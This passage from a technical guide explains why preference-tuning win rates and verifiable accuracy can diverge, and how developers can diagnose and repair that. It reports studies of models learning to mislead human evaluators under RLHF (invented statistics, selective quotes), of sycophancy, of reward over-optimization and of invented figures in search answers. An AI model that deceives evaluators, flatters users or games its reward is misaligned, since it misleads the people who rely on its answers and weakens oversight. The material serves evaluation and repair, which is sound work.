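A reference answer can raise $q$ a lot. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance and had three analysts mark each one. They then gave LLM judges pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement:

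| Reference shown to GPT-4o | All questions | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human-written answer | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Arena-Hard's judge writes its own solution before comparing the answers, a method similar to the one in the middle row. Writing a solution first helps on questions the judge can solve and may hurt on the others, though the drop from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error.

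The reference answers given to a judge have to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references for MT-bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. When they deliberately gave judges wrong references, agreement on one set of questions was 0.21, compared with 0.46 when judges had no reference.

They also report that when judges marked one answer at a time, a small judge with good references outperformed a large one that relied on its own references (0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B against 0.52 for GPT-4o). When judges compared pairs of answers, as they do for a win rate, the small judge scored lower (0.56 against 0.64).

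Reference answers are less suitable for open-ended tasks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested a judge on news summaries. Showing it the original article made its complaints more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that improvement. There are many good ways to summarise an article, and the judge may have treated differences from the reference as errors. AgentJudgeBench also found that a reference answer sometimes made judges less accurate, while a structured list of criteria improved accuracy by up to 6.5 points.

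Reference answers work best on questions with a single right answer, which a scoring program could often mark anyway. They are useful when the wording varies too much for a program to mark. But even with a reference, a checkpoint can still win on style when both answers are right.

### Voters without an answer key

Human voters face the same problem, and few Arena visitors will spend the three to five minutes that the graduate students spent checking a comparison.

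Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on training against such judgments, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgments of similar answers. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

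Wen and colleagues then paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge whether answers from before and after training were correct. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
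| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The story model had become better at defending wrong answers, with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that the students wrote. The judges approved single answers rather than comparing pairs, but a model that gains approval this way would presumably win more comparisons too.

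In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code for the story task. The training program cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. Neither the language model nor the reward model could usually identify the right answer, so the language model could only learn to make its answers sound right.

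Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with full stories, a newer base model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they left out the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text evidently explains why the model couldn't improve, but it may not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original set-up.

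They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would also approve more of the corrected model's remaining errors. They didn't test the programming result, but the code for that experiment cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Wen and colleagues replied in an online version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies with smaller computing budgets than the leading labs also cut long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since an Arena voter who pastes in a long report may not reread it before voting. But a hurried reader can still check a sentence or two, while this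 reward model couldn't check any.

The original experiment is best treated as a demonstration of what happens when $q$ is close to 50%, where training favours persuasive answers almost regardless of whether they are correct. It is poor evidence about how much ordinary preference tuning misleads people. The corrected run suggests that when the reward distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, answering correctly may be the easiest way for a model to earn a high reward.

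### Invented figures in search answers

Answers based on web searches are especially hard to judge, because they can look well sourced and still contradict their sources. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that was asked the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had found didn't include the cost. An LLM judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them contained a price per square foot.

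In a larger test of three judges, the best scored 58.7% without the source (chance is 50%), and the worst scored 77.5% with it. A voter who doesn't open the links is in much the same position as the judges without the source.

There is a little direct evidence that voters miss such errors. In *DR-Arena*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an LLM examiner test six AI research systems using checklists of facts taken from live web pages. The examiner's ranking matched the one from human votes on Search Arena, except that two adjacent systems, Claude Opus 4.1 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, were swapped. After reading some of the answers, the researchers suggested that voters had liked Claude's better writing and overlooked numbers it had invented, which the examiner penalised.

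That is a plausible reading of the individual answers, but a weak explanation of the ranking. The two systems were only 5 rating points apart on Search Arena, equivalent to a win rate of 50.7%, so chance could easily have put them in either order.

Another result from DR-Arena, however, suggests that human voters notice some factual errors. Without the checklists, the examiner missed subtle fabrications, and its rank correlation with the human votes fell from 0.94 to 0.83. But with only six systems, a drop of that size reflects just a few changes in the ranking.

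### Agreeing with the user

In the cases so far, a wrong answer wins because the judge doesn't notice the error. But when a model tells users what they want to hear, a habit called *sycophancy*, the error itself can win votes.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure this contract is legally binding, so what should I do next?" but the contract isn't binding. One answer corrects the user, and the other accepts the claim and gives helpful next steps. The user may well vote for the second answer because they believe the claim. Since preference tuning doesn't use the reason for a vote, the language model may learn to agree with users in general.

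Wen and colleagues list sycophantic, assertive and wordy answers among the flawed ones that people tend to approve, citing 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy.

In terms of the formula, sycophancy can push $q$ below 50% on the prompts where a user holds a false belief. Imagine that all the newly wrong answers in the worked example agree with a mistaken user and win 70% of the time. The win rate becomes

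$$0.88 \times 0.6 + 0.04 \times 0.75 + 0.08 \times 0.7 = 0.614$$

or 61.4%, compared with 57.8% before. Each new error of this kind now raises the win rate, whereas an ordinary error lowers it a little. A developer who simply trained for longer on such votes could expect more of them.

The source of the votes probably matters. Chandna and colleagues distinguish user feedback, which they say has already led products to mislead people, from feedback by hired annotators. Annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions and have less reason to want a particular reply. Arena visitors are closer to users in that they write their own prompts. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which shows that the risk is real.

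Ordinary verifiable tests can miss sycophancy completely because their questions, such as those in GSM8K, don't include a wrong answer suggested by the user. A developer can test for it by asking each question twice, once as written and once with a wrong suggestion such as "I think it's 20", and counting how often a right answer becomes wrong. If this happens more often after preference tuning than at the SFT checkpoint, the tuning has made the model more sycophantic, even if its normal score hasn't changed.

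### Finding out where the wins come from

A developer can measure every term in the formula. Start with prompts that have reference answers, generate one answer from each checkpoint, and mark both with a scorer that tolerates differences in format. Then have the usual judge compare the same two answers, in both orders and without seeing the reference. Finally, sort the verdicts by whether correctness changed. With 1,000 prompts, the worked example would look like this:

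| Correctness | Prompts | Won by the tuned checkpoint | Effect on the win rate, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 880 | 528 (60%) | +8.8 points |
| Newly right | 40 | 30 (75%) | +1.0 |
| Newly wrong | 80 | 20 (25%) | −2.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 578 (57.8%) | +7.8 |

Here the whole gain comes from prompts on which accuracy didn't change. That row is worth dividing again by whether both answers are right or both are wrong. Wins where both are right may reflect clearer explanations, which users would welcome. It is more worrying if the wins come where both are wrong, because the new checkpoint may just be more convincing when it is mistaken, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

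The estimates in the small rows are noisy. The 95% interval is roughly 16% to 34% for the 25% measured on 80 newly wrong prompts, and about 62% to 88% for the 75% measured on 40 newly right ones. These intervals are narrow enough to distinguish a judge that usually notices errors from one that rewards them, but too wide to compare two good judges. Pooling several tests would narrow them.

Test questions may also give a misleading value for $s$, since people probably care less about tone in an algebra problem than in a request for advice. Including checkable prompts from the preference test itself is better, even though somebody has to find the right answers. At three to five minutes per comparison, checking 500 pairs would take 25 to 42 hours.

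An LLM can't do all of this checking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* studies methods that use a few trusted labels to correct many LLM verdicts. It proves that no such method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.

Even with a small sample, the developer can read the wrong answers that won. In the example, 20 newly wrong answers each beat a correct one. If most of them agree with a mistake in the prompt, the preference data probably rewards sycophancy, and if most cite figures that don't exist, the judge needs access to the sources.

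## When the training causes the divergence, and how to repair it

Preference tuning could make a model less accurate even if the judge preferred the correct answer in every pair. The usual training methods can make the model less likely to produce a correct solution while teaching it to prefer that solution to an incorrect one. They can also weaken skills that the preference data doesn't cover.

### A lower loss and a rarer solution

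The DPO loss depends on how far each answer's probability has moved since the start of training. For the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, let

$$\Delta_w = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \qquad \Delta_l = \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The loss on the pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the margin, $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$. It falls if the preferred answer becomes more likely, but it can fall just as much if both answers become less likely and the rejected one drops further.

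Suppose the preferred answer is a correct solution to a mathematics problem, the rejected one is a wrong solution, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct solution | −20 | −24 |
| Log-probability of the wrong solution | −21 | −30 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.1 × (−4 + 9) = 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |

The loss has fallen by almost a third, yet the correct solution is now about 55 times ($e^4$) less likely, and the wrong one about 8,100 times less likely.

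Probabilities add up to 1, so other answers have gained what these two lost. That may be harmless, because a log-probability of −20 is a probability of only about two in a billion, and the model can write the same solution in many other ways. If those became more likely, accuracy might even improve.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answers' probability *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse. To show that catastrophic displacement can happen in very simple conditions, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

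The update moves the model along the difference between its internal vectors for the two words, "No" and "Never". These words have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share, including the negative meaning. The remaining vector can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

### Pairs that differ by one token

Mathematics is especially prone to this problem because a correct and an incorrect solution can be almost identical. Changing one token turns "2 + 2 = 4" into "2 + 2 = 5", as Pal and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper on the Smaug model and Meng and colleagues repeated.

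The two answers are identical up to the last token, so the shared part cancels out of the margin. Suppose the model starts by giving "4" a probability of 90%, "5" a probability of 5%, and everything else 5%. After an update, these probabilities are 60%, 0.1% and 39.9%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.533 because the probability of "5" is now close to zero, but the model now gets the sum right only 60% of the time.

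In longer solutions, the text after the changed token may also be the same in both answers. Training then pushes the same words up in one context and down in another that looks nearly identical to the network, and the two pushes interfere. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the hidden embeddings, the vectors the network computes as it reads each answer. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

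$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means a more similar pair and, in their experiments, more displacement.

They also found that preference tuning meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. The same filter may not suit mathematics, because pairs that differ only in the mistake identify it most precisely.

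### When a falling probability does no harm

A drop in the preferred answers' probability doesn't prove that training has damaged the model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO usually starts from a model that has just learned to imitate the preferred answers, so almost any move away from that model will make those answers less likely on average. In their experiments, the win rate rose at first as the probability fell, and declined only after the model had moved further from its starting point.

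In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens lose probability. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer typically dropped by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. A few outliers therefore account for much of the displacement, which helps explain why the model's writing can still improve.

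The model can replace an unlikely word in a letter or an essay with a different one, but in a calculation the unlikely word might be the result itself. That would fit the uneven damage to GSM8K scores, but Im and colleagues ran no mathematics or coding tests, so this is a guess.

### Training too far

When developers use a separate reward model, the language model they are training can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then trained the language model against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

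They describe the gold score in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where the proxy picks the best of $n$ answers, and for reinforcement learning, the gains are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and $b$ reflects how quickly its errors reduce that benefit. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the gain is largest at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, and falls to zero at $d = 4$, a KL divergence of 16.

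Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early.

The gold score is also a measure of preference, so these curves don't directly show what happens to accuracy. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports a run against a reward model in which accuracy rose to about 0.8 by step 100, then fell to nearly zero by step 150, while the average reward kept rising. The training problems in that run varied in how easy their answers were to verify. On a set of easily verified mathematics problems, accuracy reached about 0.8 by step 120 and stayed there.

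DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. When $\beta$ let the model move far from its starting point, the win rate was often highest after only a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. The decline was smaller for larger models and for those trained with IPO. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the model's implied rankings predicted the win rate well, so a developer has to test the saved checkpoints to find the peak.

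More preference data moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once the divergence reaches about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, increasing it further brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 10.3 to 12.6 and the best possible gain by only about 11%. The experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, closely matched this pattern.

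### Skills missing from the preference data

A model can also lose a skill because the new training data contain little of it. Updates that improve the model's letters and advice change weights it also uses for algebra, and the data contain too little algebra to correct the damage.

Results for code are mixed at best. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) reports that when already fine-tuned models went through preference tuning, results on tests of whether programs worked got worse in 47.4% of cases, stayed flat in 36.8% and improved in 15.8%. Qualities such as readability and style improved consistently, so a judge reading the programs would probably have concluded that the models had improved.

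However, whether a task appears in the preference data is a poor guide to how much the model will forget. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences about company filings, repeating the run with eight random seeds, and tested three tasks:

| Task | In the preference data? | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a tool call | Yes | −3.5 points |
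| Extracting three fields from a passage | No | −0.6 |
| Choosing one of five category labels | No | −30 |

Most of the preferred answers were about 200 words, while the labelling task needs only a short label. Yuan suggests that performance drops more on tasks whose format differs from that of the preferred answers. Performance on the extraction task may also have held up because at least half its items concerned the same companies and sections of filings as the preference data. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

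The training method matters as well. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the base model Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples or prompts at a time:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Imitating chat answers | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |
| RL on chat prompts with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
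| RL on mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |

Training the model to imitate other models' conversations lowered its MATH500 score by 25 points. Reinforcement learning on conversation raised the score by almost 8 points, even though the reward model was never given a reference answer. Better formatting explains little of that gain, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. The results probably differ partly because reinforcement learning works with answers the model already produces, so it tends to change the model less.

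In one of the clearest cases of a win rate and verifiable scores rising together, MATH500 and AlpacaEval 2 scores rose in all eight of the reinforcement learning runs that Yin and colleagues compare. Yet the sizes of the two gains are almost uncorrelated across the runs (0.08). For MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the correlation is −0.65, which could be chance with so few runs. A base model has more to gain than one that has already been through SFT, so a developer tuning a finished assistant may not see similar improvements.

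### Long working and readable answers

Hard problems often need pages of working, but readers usually want short, tidy answers. If one reward covers the whole output, training for readability can discourage the working needed to get the right answer. The loss in accuracy should then be largest on the hardest problems. In the table above, the model trained on chat nearly matches the one trained on mathematics on MATH500 but trails it by 2.6 points on AIME. Qwen3-32B's AIME score also fell slightly as its Arena-Hard score rose, though most of that drop came before the stage that used human preferences.

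Ranking only a model's final answers, and not its reasoning, should reduce the conflict between preference training and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues did this with their reasoning models, so the reward model could not penalise a long or messy trace, and the models' performance on mathematics held steady or improved.

### Adding an SFT term

The most direct repair for likelihood displacement is to add a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely:

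$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The second term is the ordinary SFT loss, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the two-solution example, the first term fell by 0.219 while the correct solution's log-probability fell by 4. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, that drop adds 0.4 to the loss, so the update raises the total loss by 0.181.

Meng and colleagues tried this with SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, using preference pairs chosen by their stronger reward model:

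| | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 68.69 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | 55.65 | 53.7 |
| SimPO with an SFT term | 64.06 | 41.4 |

The SFT term recovered about two thirds of the lost GSM8K score, at the cost of 44% of the win-rate gain.

Other results are less encouraging. Im and colleagues compared DPO, DPO with an SFT term, and their own method, N-DPO, on three models. Each cell gives the change in length-controlled win rate, followed by the average change on seven tests of knowledge and common sense:

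| Starting model | DPO | DPO with an SFT term | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +5.5, −2.8 | +1.9, +3.9 | +7.3, −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +2.9, −3.2 | −14.7, +0.5 | +6.1, +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | +4.5, −1.6 | −1.8, −4.9 | +5.4, +0.7 |

With the SFT term, Llama's win rate fell from 18.8% to 4.1%, and OLMo got worse on both measures. The preferred answers came from a public dataset, and imitating them may have made a good model write like a weaker one.

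N-DPO avoids pushing the model to imitate anything. It adds a penalty whenever the combined probability of the two answers changes:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2$$

The bars denote per-token averages, so long answers don't dominate. If the rejected answer loses probability, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to shift that probability to the preferred answer. N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models, but the only results covered here come from its inventors. Yuan also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple testing.

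An SFT term also can't protect skills that the preferred answers don't use. Yuan's training included one, which kept the preferred answers' probability almost unchanged, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Accuracy on the labelling task still fell by 30 points. Yuan didn't test training without the SFT term, so the drop might have been larger without it.

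### Staying closer to the starting model

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller. After users complained that the released SimPO models had become worse at mathematics, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct again at several rates and tested it with ZeroEval, a different test suite:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
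| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 (the released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate kept two thirds of the win-rate gain and cut the GSM8K drop from 21.1 points to 1.5. That looks like a better trade-off than the SFT term, although the GSM8K figures come from different test set-ups. The original learning rate added another 9 points of win rate but lost almost 20 more points on GSM8K.

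The released SimPO model evidently did answer GSM8K questions less accurately, since its score fell by 13 points in the original tests and by 21 on ZeroEval. But its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points in the original tests, compared with 6.8 on ZeroEval. It probably still had most of the knowledge, and part of the problem may have been how it wrote its answers.

Lowering the learning rate isn't always necessary. SimPO raised the win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it while its GSM8K and MMLU scores held steady, and changing the learning rate made little difference. The tuned model rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena. Meng and colleagues don't know why Gemma and Llama behaved so differently, so a developer should try two or three learning rates on each new starting model instead of copying one that worked on another model.

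### Pairs labelled by correctness

If the preference data contain no mathematics, a developer can add some by having the model solve each problem several times, checking the answers, and pairing a correct solution with a wrong one. This removes the judge's errors from those pairs, but it doesn't fix the weaknesses of the DPO loss. Correct and wrong solutions from the same model are often similar, which makes displacement more likely.

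DPO may also fail to overturn a mistake the model strongly favours. Suppose the correct solution starts at a log-probability of −20 and the wrong one at −12. If training lowers the wrong one to −17 and leaves the correct one unchanged, the loss falls to 0.474, as in the first example, but the wrong solution is still 20 times as likely as the correct one. In a study of preference rankings, Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses such an ordering, and that most of the tuned models they tested gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs.

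Generating new preference pairs as the model changes should help, because each round targets the model's current mistakes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested this, with a verifier scoring mathematics and a reward model scoring conversation. DPO with regularly refreshed pairs did about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on only one kind of reward barely improved performance on the other kind of task or made it worse, but adding a second stage with the other reward helped.

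### Mixing verifiable rewards into the last stage

Developers can also reward correct answers directly while they train on preferences. Yin and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts. In one run, the reward model scored everything. In the other, a verifier took over the mathematics half:

| Who scored the mathematics | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
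| Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Verifier | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

The verifier raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points, or 12 problems, but lowered one win rate by 7.5 points and the other by almost nothing. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may not recur in a repeat run. The Olmo 3 32B models' scores on AlpacaEval 2 also fell during reinforcement learning that included verifiable rewards.

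Combining both rewards on the same answer is harder. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reward model adds a score for quality, a wrong answer with a quality score of 1.8 beats a correct one with 0.5. *Hybrid Reinforcement* reports that naive combinations like this performed poorly, while its own method, which anchors the reward to the verifier, achieved higher accuracy. The general idea is to use the reward model to rank correct answers against each other, and wrong ones against each other, without letting a well-written wrong answer outscore a correct one.

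### Telling the causes apart

The right repair depends on the cause, but several causes look the same in a table of scores. Each test below should distinguish the cause beside it from the others.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls, but many answers marked wrong look right | Format failure | Re-mark the saved answers with a tolerant scorer. The loss should disappear. |
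| Correct solutions become less likely, especially in pairs that nearly match | Likelihood displacement | Retrain without the most similar pairs, to the same KL divergence. Accuracy should recover even though the model has moved just as far. |
| The training reward rises while accuracy falls | Over-optimization | Have people or an unrelated judge compare the saved checkpoints. Their win rate should peak and then fall. |
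| Skills missing from the preference data fall, while the outside win rate still rises | Forgetting | Add examples of the missing skill and keep the other settings. That skill should recover. |
| The hardest problems suffer most, and answers show less working | Pressure towards short answers | Ask both checkpoints for full working with the same token budget. The gap should close. |
| Wrong answers beat correct ones | Judge error | Give the judge reference answers. The win-rate gain should shrink, but accuracy won't change. |

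It makes sense to start by re-marking answers and asking for full working, which take hours, because the tests that involve retraining may take days. Another quick check is to measure how much probability each checkpoint gives to known correct answers. In Yuan's experiment, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for labelling, and the losses in accuracy followed the same order.

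The same run can diverge for more than one reason. Midway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under a strict scorer but 98.8% under a tolerant one, because the model had started writing "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". Around the same time, the model produced a burst of invalid labels on the labelling task. Invalid labels became less common later in training, but the number of valid but wrong labels kept growing.

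## Weighing the two kinds of evidence in a release decision

Suppose a developer can release only one of several tuned checkpoints, some with higher win rates and others with better mathematics scores. Averaging the two measures requires deciding how many points of win rate a point in mathematics is worth, and nothing in the data shows this. With equal weights, a checkpoint that gained 15 points of win rate and lost 10 on GSM8K would beat one that gained 2 points on both. Several tuning methods in the SimPO experiments produced roughly this combination of a higher win rate and a lower GSM8K score.

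It is safer to use the verifiable scores as limits and the win rate to choose among the checkpoints that stay within them:

1. Write down what the release should improve, and for which users.
2. For each verifiable task that matters to those users, fix the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results.
3. Compare each checkpoint with the current model, and reject it unless the 95% interval for the change excludes a larger loss.
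4. Among the checkpoints that remain, choose the one with the highest style-controlled win rate.

### Setting the limits

The third step puts the burden of proof on the new checkpoint. A small test will often find "no significant loss" simply because it is small, so the developer needs positive evidence that any loss is tolerable. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority* test. If $b$ of $n$ answers are newly right, $c$ are newly wrong, and the limit is $\delta$, the checkpoint passes when

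$$\frac{b-c}{n} - 1.96 \times \text{SE} > -\delta$$

A checkpoint whose true loss is exactly $\delta$ passes about 2.5% of the time. Adding tasks doesn't make it easier for a bad checkpoint to pass, because it has to pass all of them. But testing more checkpoints raises the chance that a bad one gets through. If ten checkpoints all have a true loss of exactly $\delta$, the chance that at least one passes can reach 22%.

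The limit also determines how large the test must be. A limit of 1 point requires about 9,000 questions if answers change as often as in the earlier GSM8K example. With fewer questions, the developer has to either loosen the limit or often reject good checkpoints.

How much loss is acceptable depends on the product. A one-point drop in accuracy means ten more wrong answers per thousand questions, which hardly matters in a tool for drafting emails but might in a mathematics tutor. If the release is supposed to improve mathematics, the interval for the gain should lie entirely above zero, not just within the loss limit. The Qwen team accepted slightly lower scores on hard problems in return for a more versatile model. That is a reasonable choice, but it is easier to defend if the developer states beforehand how much loss it will accept.

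Small losses can also accumulate. Five releases in a row could each pass despite scoring 1 point below the previous one, leaving the last 5 points below the original model. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the current model would reveal the total drop.

### Choosing among ten checkpoints

Say a developer has ten tuned checkpoints and wants to release one that gives better everyday answers. The developer allows a loss of at most 1.5 points on 4,000 mathematics problems and 2 points on 1,500 coding problems. About 10% of the mathematics answers and 8% of the coding answers differ from the current model's, so the standard errors of the score changes are 0.5 and 0.73 points. A judge also compares each checkpoint with the current model on 600 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 2 points.

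Six of the ten pass. These are the four with the highest win rates:

| Checkpoint | Style-controlled win rate | Mathematics change (95% interval) | Coding change (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | −1.2 (−2.2 to −0.2) | +0.3 (−1.2 to 1.7) | Fails mathematics |
| B | 56% | −0.2 (−1.2 to 0.8) | +0.1 (−1.3 to 1.6) | Passes |
| C | 54% | +0.6 (−0.4 to 1.6) | −0.8 (−2.2 to 0.6) | Fails coding |
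| D | 53% | +0.9 (−0.1 to 1.9) | +0.5 (−0.9 to 2.0) | Passes |

A developer who looked only at votes would release A. Its measured loss in mathematics is within the 1.5-point limit, but the true loss could be as large as 2.2 points. If the true loss is 1.2 points, showing that it is within the limit would take about 43,000 problems, so A isn't worth pursuing. C is harder to rule out. If its coding loss stayed at 0.8 points, about 2,100 problems would be enough to show that it is within the limit. The developer should decide in advance how many problems to add, because testing until a checkpoint passes lets bad ones through.

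That leaves B as the choice, but its 56% win rate is probably too high, because the developer picked B partly for that result and luck can raise a measured win rate. If ten checkpoints are equally well liked and their measurement errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. With a standard error of 2 points, that is about 3 points, so the best of ten checkpoints no better than the current model would score about 53%. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors for two checkpoints, 1.27 for six and 2.25 for fifty.

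In practice the checkpoints' errors are somewhat correlated, because every checkpoint answers the same prompts and is compared with the same opponent. If the correlation is 0.5, the inflation for ten checkpoints falls from 3.1 points to 2.2.

Real checkpoints also differ in how well people like them, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true win rates have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the winner's expected lead over the average checkpoint, and the share of that lead that will survive a new test, are

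$$\text{lead} = k\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2} \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where $k$ is the multiplier. With ten checkpoints and $\tau$ also at 2 points, the winner leads the average by 4.4 points, and half of that disappears on new prompts.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again. Suppose B wins 53.4% of comparisons on 2,000 new prompts, with an interval from 51.2% to 55.6%. People seem to prefer it to the current model, and 53.4% is the figure to publish. Verifiable scores should be retested too, since luck often helps checkpoints that only just pass a limit.

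### When the two results agree or split

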